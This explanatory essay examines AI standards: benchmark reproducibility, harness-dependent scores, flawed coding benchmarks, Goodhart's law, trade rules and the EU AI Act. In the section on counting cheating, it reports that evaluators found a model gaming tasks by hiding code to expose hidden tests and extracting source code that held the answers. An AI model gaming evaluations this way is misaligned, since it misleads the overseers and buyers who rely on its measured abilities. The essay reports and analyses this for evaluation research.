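Comparing risk with an alternative is much harder for a general-purpose model. Someone has to choose the alternative, and that choice can decide the result. A model that gives advice about dangerous viruses might look fairly harmless compared with a determined expert in a library, but not compared with an amateur who would otherwise have given up. Small increases in risk can also accumulate if developers compare each new model with those already available. A release that adds 10 per cent to the existing risk may seem acceptable, but eight such releases in a row would more than double it. Road deaths are easy to count, but nobody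 can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The comparison also leaves out who bears the risk. A patient may accept a diagnostic tool's errors in return for a faster diagnosis, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack gets no benefit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers in risky jobs, but 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. The numbers are debatable, but they show that a public body can set a limit and defend it.

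It is probably best for standards bodies to define the measurements and for customers to choose how much risk to accept when they alone bear it. When outsiders bear it, a legislature or regulator should set the limit on risk. Yoo would object that industry can influence governments too, and that standards adapt more easily than laws. Both points are fair, but ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the limit to the developer, who has the most to gain from a loose one.

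### Does the minimum become the maximum?

A common objection to baselines is that companies will do only what the standard requires. In Akerlof's car example, every car above the minimum sells at the same price, so an owner gains nothing by making a good car better. A pass-or-fail certificate can have the same effect. NTIA reports a related worry from cybersecurity, that voluntary standards without firm requirements give companies too little reason to improve.

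One reply is that a minimum still forces the firms below it to improve, and those firms may cause most of the harm. If a boiler code makes the worst tenth of manufacturers use thicker plates, it can save many lives even if the best manufacturers never change. This reply is persuasive when the worst products cause most of the accidents, but less so for advanced AI, where a few leading developers make the most capable models and may therefore create much of the risk.

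Economists have also found that a minimum can raise the quality of the best products. If the maker of a cheap product has to improve it, the maker of a better product faces closer competition and may improve its own to stay ahead. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, call it a standard finding that minimums benefit the buyers of good products, but add that a higher minimum can raise the price of those products when rising costs tempt some firms to cheat on a reputation for high quality. The standard finding also assumes that buyers can recognise the better product, and buyers often can't judge how safe an AI model is.

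Committees can weaken the objection by using grades instead of a single pass mark, as European energy labels do for fridges, so that a firm still gains from doing better than the minimum. They can also raise or lower the minimum. ASME has since reduced its factor of safety to 3.5 for many vessels because steel, welding and inspection have improved. American negligence law also gives a firm that knows of a danger a reason to do more than the standard requires, because compliance usually helps the firm's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

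So far, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't appear to have become a maximum for the largest AI developers. Several of them publish test results and safety policies that the standard doesn't require. They could publish less if customers began to accept the certificate instead.

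## How do standards make progress measurable?

A certificate is either valid or not, so it can't show whether an organisation or its technology is getting better. Either kind of progress can happen without the other. An organisation makes progress when it gets closer to a goal, such as having a tested plan for every kind of accident, while a technology makes progress when it does something better than before, as when a new battery stores more energy than the last one.

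### Maturity models

A maturity model is a scale for an organisation's progress. The best-known one, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, when the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge its software suppliers. It has five levels. For the way an AI developer handles incidents, they would look roughly like this:

1. Initial: the response depends on who happens to be on duty.
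2. Managed: each project has a plan and follows it.
3. Defined: the whole company uses one procedure, which projects adapt.
4. Quantitatively managed: the company measures how long it takes to detect and fix problems, and sets targets.
5. Optimising: the company uses those measurements to find causes and improve the procedure.

The numbers are only ranks, so moving from level 1 to level 2 may take much more or less work than moving from 4 to 5, and averages can mislead. A firm at level 5 in testing, 5 in record-keeping and 1 in security averages 3.7, which hides the weakness an attacker would exploit. CMMI deals with this by awarding a level only to organisations that meet all the requirements for that level and the levels below it.

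*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one IT company and found that those made with more mature processes had fewer defects. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to a single company. A developer could also move from level 2 to level 4 in process maturity while its models became more dangerous, so tracking the technology requires measuring the models themselves.

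### What a measurement standard has to fix

A measurement standard has to fix five things, and the rules for records in the 100 metres illustrate all of them:

- Quantity: the time from the starting signal to the finish.
- Procedure: an electronic timer starts with the gun, and a camera records the finish.
- Conditions: the tailwind must not exceed 2 metres per second.
- Scoring: a runner finishes when the torso reaches the line, and anyone who starts too early is disqualified.
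- Uncertainty: officials round times up to the next hundredth of a second, so they don't claim more precision than they have.

In June 2008 Tyson Gay ran 100 metres in 9.68 seconds, when the world record was 9.72. He had a tailwind of 4.1 metres per second, so the time did not count as a record.

For a test of an AI model, the quantity might be the proportion of graduate-level science questions the model answers correctly. The procedure includes the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts. The conditions include the tools and the amount of computation the model may use. The scoring rule has to cover cases such as a right answer in the wrong format, and the report should give a margin of error.

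Evaluators don't always use the same questions from a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses only 484 because the rest don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for its model GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These differences matter very little. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 problems would change one model's published score from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. The software around the model matters much more. When Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly.

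### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725 is a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, such as laboratory tests for the sulphur content of fuel. It distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test on identical material within a short time, using the same method, operator and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method with their own staff and equipment.

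Suppose three laboratories each run the same benchmark three times on the same model, with these scores in per cent:

| Laboratory | Scores | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 61, 62, 63 | 62 | 1 |
| B | 66, 68, 70 | 68 | 4 |
| C | 64, 65, 66 | 65 | 1 |

The variance measures how far the scores spread around their mean. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. The average variance within a laboratory, *s*<sub>r</sub>², is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.

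The three means have a variance of 9. Some of this is just chance, because each mean comes from only three runs, and that part is 2/3. The variance between laboratories, *s*<sub>L</sub>², is therefore 9 − 2/3, or about 8.33. ISO 5725 adds the two to get the total variance for results from different laboratories:

*s*<sub>R</sub>² = *s*<sub>r</sub>² + *s*<sub>L</sub>² = 2 + 8.33 = 10.33.

The square roots give standard deviations of about 1.4 points within a laboratory and 3.2 points across laboratories. Multiplying each by 2.8 gives the gap that two single results should exceed only about one time in 20, which is 4 points within one laboratory and 9 points between two. So if laboratory A scores this model at 62 and laboratory B scores a rival at 69, the rival may be no better. A 7-point gap within one laboratory would be fairly good evidence of a difference.

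More runs wouldn't solve the problem. With 100 runs at each laboratory, chance would almost disappear from the means, but the 8.33 would remain, because it comes from differences in prompts, tools and time limits. The only way to reduce it is to specify the procedure more tightly. (Three laboratories are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate. Real studies typically use at least eight.)

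Studies of this kind are rare in AI. In the closest common practice, an evaluator reproduces someone else's published result before measuring anything new. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, describes doing this with OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4.

NIST has recommended a statistical model that divides the variance differently, into variation between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, a group of models averages about 83 per cent on each of two sets of tasks. One set contains word problems about small tables, and the other contains logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models' answers to the same question changed more from one attempt to the next on the logic set than on the table set. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to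 someone who needs the same answer every time. Neither part of NIST's variance includes differences between laboratories, which have to be measured separately.

### Reliable results can still be wrong

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If teachers marked essays by counting the words, the marks would be reliable, because every teacher would give the same ones, but they would be a poor guide to the quality of the writing. Repeatability and reproducibility are both forms of reliability, so a method can do well on ISO 5725's measures of them without being valid.

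In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to define the ability they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to ask whether test results are likely to hold in real use. It also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark instead of the ability they meant to measure. They should therefore compare the machine's marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

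NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions. A model that gets the same 178 right every time has an accuracy of 89.9 per cent on those questions, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, that figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, even if the 198 are a random sample. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not in their estimated accuracy on similar questions.

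### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the AI model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. In September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got two different scores on it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came mostly from the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes two. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises long histories so that they fit. The results at each setting for how much the model reasons were:

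| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures therefore differ in effort as well as harness, though effort makes little difference in the right-hand column. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

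OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, the score of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

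Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, a gap of 92 points. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points, so the comparison overstated the progress, though the improvement was still eightfold.

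Which harness is fairer depends on the question. OpenAI reasonably argues that identical conditions can be unfair, because its models learn to rely on their earlier reasoning and customers use them that way. But every provider's own software is different, so results from it compare whole products, not just models. ARC Prize now reports both figures with labels, which seems right. Buyers should probably care more about the higher figure, while researchers comparing models from several companies need the lower one.

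Readers also need to know what a score measures. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Both can be true, because the score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a human reference point, so a player can solve every game and still score below 100 per cent.

### Three ways to count cheating

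METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the time people need increases. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

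- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success;
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the four cheating attempts are discarded. METR had few long tasks, so the choice of rule could move the end of the curve a long way.

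None of the three rules is clearly valid. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it assumes the model cheats on typical tasks, but it may well cheat mostly on the ones it finds hardest. A standard requiring everyone to use METR's usual rule would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't necessarily make them a better measure of ability. The evaluator also has to detect the cheating first, and METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how much of it occurs.

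METR handled the reporting well. It published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust measurements. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and that METR had changed no conclusions as a result. Someone who saw only the figure of 11.3 hours would not know how uncertain it was.

### The SWE-bench audits

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault in open-source software. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was at the time. Hidden tests then check whether the model's repair works and whether it breaks anything else. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

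In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and stopped using the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, a correct repair failed unless the model named a function "get_annotation". In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

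That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16 per cent of the set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score less than 84 per cent. The best model had already reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further progress made without such knowledge.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions word for word, which means they had seen at least some of this material in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. The audit doesn't establish how many points contamination added to each model's score. It also concentrated on problems that were hard for o3,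 so it was much better suited to finding tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had described as "contamination-resistant" in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a human check found 200 broken problems among the 731 public ones, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

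The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the problems were sound, the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs, and a model can guess or remember what an unfair test requires, so flaws can raise a score as well as lower it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before the test starts.

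OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it isn't a neutral judge. But it published examples that outsiders can check against the original software, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" as well.

### Attempts at a common procedure

MLCommons has some of the most detailed rules. Its MLPerf benchmarks, which began in 2018, measure how quickly computers train and run AI models. For training, the main category fixes the model, the data and the target accuracy, and measures the time taken to reach that accuracy. Participants repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. They can choose the chips and much of the software, because the benchmark compares those. An open category also lets them change the model.

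MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, first released in full in December 2024. It specifies 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, a large set of prompts, half of them secret, and an automatic method for judging the answers. The grades compare a system with a reference system. If the reference gives unacceptable answers 2 per cent of the time, a system that does so between 1 and 3 per cent of the time is graded "Good". AILuminate doesn't specify which grade is safe enough for a given use. The 2024 version tests only single replies, so it doesn't measure how a system behaves in a long conversation or as an agent with access to tools.

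ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers classification, such as sorting email into spam and genuine messages. It sets out how to calculate and report the usual measures, and how to keep a comparison fair. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are spam. A filter that lets everything through is 95 per cent accurate but catches no spam. Another filter flags 60 emails, of which 40 are spam. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 97 per cent, but its recall (the share of spam it catches) is 80 per cent and its precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) is 67 per cent. Users of the document choose the data, measure and pass mark themselves. It is useful for spam filters and medical scans but doesn't help much with judging a chatbot's advice, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

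Judging by its title, IEEE P3419 is more directly relevant. The IEEE Computer Society lists it as a "Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation", but it is still a project, so it does not yet set a standard for anyone outside the working group.

NIST has moved faster by publishing guidance instead of a formal standard. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results. Its use is voluntary, and it doesn't prescribe one benchmark or harness. The International Network was still citing the draft when it published its own guidance in July.

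The Network's guidance gives a useful rule for what to hold constant. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare how models respond to them, but not if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record every change and its effect on the results. This rule would have allowed either harness for ARC-AGI-3, provided the evaluator stated the purpose. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or discuss agents in any depth.

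In July, NIST also opened a testbed called the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside experts contribute data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on data that the developers can't see. NIST (2026) promises common data, measures and scoring, and a public table of results with their uncertainty. The contributors largely choose the tasks, and developers take part voluntarily. The first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*.

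The testbed began with results from only one model, so it can't yet rank models. But NIST has successfully run such comparisons before. NTIA notes that NIST has tested companies' face-recognition systems since 2002 and has found differences in accuracy by race and gender that were common to many of them. Face recognition is easier to test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

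### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

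The law can apply even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developer releases the version with the highest score and publishes that score, the published score will average about 72.3. The extra 2.3 points are luck, and they would mostly vanish if someone else repeated the test.

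Contamination has a similar effect. If a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68 per cent. It would then rank above a model that solves 65 per cent without having memorised any answers. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the exam in advance. Developers often can't tell what was in their models' training data, because public code and discussions of it are scattered across the internet.

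### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to keep the questions secret, which largely prevents memorisation as long as they don't leak. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator normally has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls its test set "semi-private" for roughly this reason. NIST's testbed avoids the problem by having developers submit their models, though some may refuse to submit their most valuable ones.

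Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could publish the faults in SWE-bench because the problems were public. The owner of a secret test has to look for faults itself or pay trusted reviewers, and everyone else has to trust the result it reports. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the public part, that may be a sign of contamination, but only if the two parts are equally difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, but that gap alone doesn't prove contamination.

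Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly, but this breaks the record of progress. Changing the software can break it too. After its upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI retested the most important models, and its standard graph now leaves out all the older results. Replacing the questions is worse for the record, because an old model's score on the old questions can't be compared with a new model's score on the new ones.

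Evaluators can join the two series by giving both tests to the same model. Suppose model A scores 60 on the old test, model B scores 80 on the old test and 40 on the new one, and model C scores 60 on the new one. This suggests that B is better than A and C is better than B. It doesn't show that the two 20-point improvements are equal, because a point may be harder to gain on the new test. Statistical models like NIST's can estimate the difficulty of each question and put all three AI models on one scale, but they need results from many AI models on both tests. They also overestimate the new test's difficulty if B had memorised some of the old questions. Developers may withdraw old models, so it is best to run both tests while both generations of models are still available.

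A third approach is to use several measures, which are harder to game all at once. But anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each measure counts. If one model scores 80 for coding and 60 for safety, and another scores 70 and 75, the second leads 72.5 to 70 with equal weights. If coding counts for three-quarters, the first leads 75 to about 71. Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, for example, both took their problems from the history of software projects and had many of the same faults.

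Updating a test makes its scores harder to compare over time, a problem school testing has faced for decades. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress runs a main test, which it updates as teaching changes, and a separate long-term test that has changed much less since the early 1970s. AI evaluators could likewise keep a small secret test unchanged and update a larger one. Running both would cost more, and the unchanged test would be informative only until the best models answered nearly every question correctly.

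## How do standards make requirements the same across firms and countries?

A firm with a sound test result may have to repeat the test in each country where it wants to sell. Suppose a small company makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in five countries. Each country requires its own bias test costing £200,000, and the company expects to earn £100,000 per country before paying for the tests, so it enters none of them. If the governments agree to accept a single test and each charges £20,000 to process the result, the company would pay £300,000 in total and earn £500,000, so it would enter all five.

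Regulatory interoperability offers this even if the five countries' laws differ. Uniform requirements go further, because every country imposes the same obligation in the same terms.

There are many AI rules and standards to reconcile. Faveri and colleagues cite databases of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. They report that firms are unsure which of these to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but smaller firms face the problem too.

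### When one country's rule reaches others

A strict rule in a large market can change what firms do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. If a developer could extend a European rule to its other customers for £2 million a year, but would spend £3 million a year maintaining a separate version for Europe, it would follow the rule everywhere. If extending the rule cost £5 million a year, it would keep two versions.

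Whether a European AI rule spreads to other countries probably depends on the rule. A rule about training data may spread because training a large model twice is expensive, whereas developers can easily show a required notice only to European users. They can also leave Europe out of a product launch. Roberts and Ziosi think it is unclear whether companies will use European AI standards in other countries.

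People outside Europe have no vote on European rules, even when those rules change the products they use. Their national standards body can at least vote on an international standard.

### Citing a standard in law

The simplest way to make a requirement uniform is for several governments to cite the same standard. Firms in each country then have the same text to follow, and no regulator has to write the technical details itself.

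When lawmakers cite a standard, they have to choose between a specific edition and whichever edition is current. *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) gives the example of IEC 331:1970, a standard on fire-resistant cables that US federal regulations cite. With a dated reference like this one, the law doesn't change when the committee revises the standard, so it can fall behind. An undated reference keeps the law current but lets an unelected committee change what the law requires. If two countries cite different editions, their requirements are no longer the same.

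### The WTO's rule on international standards

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* pushes governments towards the same standards. A government that wants to regulate a product has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for a relevant international standard, including one that is nearly finished.
2. If there is one, Article 2.4 requires the government to use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation.
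3. The government may depart from the standard if it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.
4. If the regulation departs from the standard, or no standard exists, and trade could suffer significantly, the government must tell other members early and consider their comments.
5. If the regulation follows the standard and serves one of the listed aims, such as health or safety, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another member can try to rebut this.

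Peru won a case under Article 2.4 in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species that lives mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. The EU argued that this would mislead its consumers. The WTO's appeals body ruled that Peru had to prove that the international standard would protect consumers well enough, and that Peru had done so.

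The duty has limits. Roberts and Ziosi note that the exceptions are broad and that national rules diverge in practice. The agreement's preamble also lets each country protect health and safety at the level it considers appropriate. Central governments only have to take reasonable measures to make local governments comply, which matters in the United States, where states have written many of the AI rules. The agreement also covers products, while a chatbot used over the internet may count as a service, which comes under a different WTO agreement.

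### Mutual recognition and contracts

Two countries can keep different rules without making exporters test their products twice. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts products or test results that the other has approved.

In 1979 the European Court of Justice applied this idea to cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent. The court ruled that Germany couldn't keep out a drink that producers lawfully sold in France unless Germany had a good reason, and rejected the German government's argument that weak drinks encourage people to drink more.

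The WTO agreement requires less. Governments must give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent. They must accept foreign test results whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. Checking this usually means examining the other country's laboratories. If countries negotiate in pairs, five countries need 10 agreements and 20 countries need 190, so a common standard becomes more attractive as the group grows.

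Firms may have their own reasons to prefer a single standard or mutual recognition. Jørgensen and Schröder (2014), in *Harmonization versus Mutual Recognition*, model a few large firms that national standards have protected from foreign competition. Mutual recognition lets each firm export but also exposes it to competitors at home. A firm does better under a single global standard than under mutual recognition if that standard is its own national one, because it can export while its home market stays closed until its rivals adapt. A company that calls for common standards may therefore want others to adopt its own.

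Contracts can make requirements uniform without government involvement. A hospital group with clinics in ten countries can put the same testing clause into every contract for a diagnostic chatbot. The chatbot's maker may then demand the same evidence from the developer of the underlying model. Governments also use contracts this way when they buy products. The WTO agreement on technical barriers doesn't cover their purchasing specifications, which come under a separate procurement agreement that fewer countries have joined. A contract usually binds only its parties, however, so a patient may be unable to enforce the hospital's clause.

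### Do shared standards increase trade?

Schmidt and Steingress studied how harmonised standards affect trade, using data from 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging economies from 1995 to 2014. Their database contains more than a million voluntary standards. They count a standard as harmonised when a national body adopts one that another country has also released, and they match standards to products in the trade statistics. They then compare trade growth in products that gained a harmonised standard with growth in products that didn't.

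A new harmonised standard raised trade in the product by 0.59 per cent on average. The effect is small, but in any year more than 40 per cent of the combinations of product and country pair gained at least one such standard. Together, these standards added about 0.30 percentage points a year to growth in world trade, or up to 13 per cent of that growth. Tariff cuts contributed only a fifth as much over the same period.

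Committees may write standards for products whose trade was about to grow anyway. This is less of a concern because the two groups of products had followed similar trends beforehand. Schmidt and Steingress also obtained similar results when they predicted each country's adoption of a standard from what its neighbours did. This check is useful but imperfect, because an industry growing across a whole region could affect the neighbours as well.

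French customs records show that exports rose by 1.1 per cent among the largest quarter of exporters, with no clear effect on the rest and no significant increase in the number of exporters. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the fixed cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard, which only large firms can spread over enough sales. The records don't show which firms adopted the standards, so this explanation is partly theoretical.

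This is bad for firms even smaller than the one in the opening example. With the processing fees, the shared test still costs £300,000, which is too much for a firm that expects to earn only £200,000 across the five countries. The study covers goods such as cables and machinery, so its percentages probably don't apply to AI services, though the advantage for large firms may well apply.

### From a duty in the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

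The EU's AI Act uses the most elaborate version of citing a standard in law. It classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so the maker of such software would meet the system in this order:

1. **Duty.** The law states a general requirement. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.
2. **Request.** The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. It sent its request on high-risk systems to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023.
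3. **Drafting.** A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
4. **Publication.** The European Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The reference gives the number and title but not the text.
5. **Presumption.** Under Article 40, the authorities presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

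A standard that has completed this process is called a harmonised standard. Following it is still voluntary, and the company may show in some other way that its software is accurate enough. But it must then persuade the authorities that its method is adequate, whereas if it had followed the standard, the authorities would have to show that something was wrong.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard on accuracy dealt only with written applications, a company that also ranked video interviews would get no presumption for the videos. For some systems, applying harmonised standards also saves the cost of an outside assessment. A company that makes remote face-recognition software can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an officially recognised outside body must assess it.

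European standards also spread beyond the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the first standard for the AI Act, notes that members of the two bodies must follow rules on giving a European standard national status. BSI is still a member although Britain has left the EU, and it has published the finished text as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). A firm in Leeds can therefore follow the same document as one in Lyon. The Leeds firm gets a presumption of conformity with the Act only for what it sells in the EU, because Britain has no equivalent law.

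### One standard published, and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The first standard adopted was EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that October.

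Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers a company's processes and not its products. The European Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Following EN 18286 is good evidence that a company has met that duty, but lawyers could argue about whether it creates a presumption in the strict sense.

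The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of those rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

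The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and warns companies not to plan for another extension. If the standard on accuracy is late again, each company will have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and its competitors may decide differently. The Commission could then write common specifications itself, which the Act allows when the standards bodies fail to deliver.

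Developers of general-purpose models have even less to refer to, although their obligations have applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested a standard for them. It points them to a code of practice, but European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity.

### The United States in late 2026

The United States has no comparable system for AI. It has state and city laws, voluntary promises and some calls for national rules.

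The clearest audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's rules give auditors a formula but no pass mark. Few employers seem to have followed the law at first. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

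Some US state laws refer to standards directly. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required companies that use high-risk systems to manage the risks reasonably in light of NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The state began revising the law before it took effect. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans, but it doesn't specify which ones.

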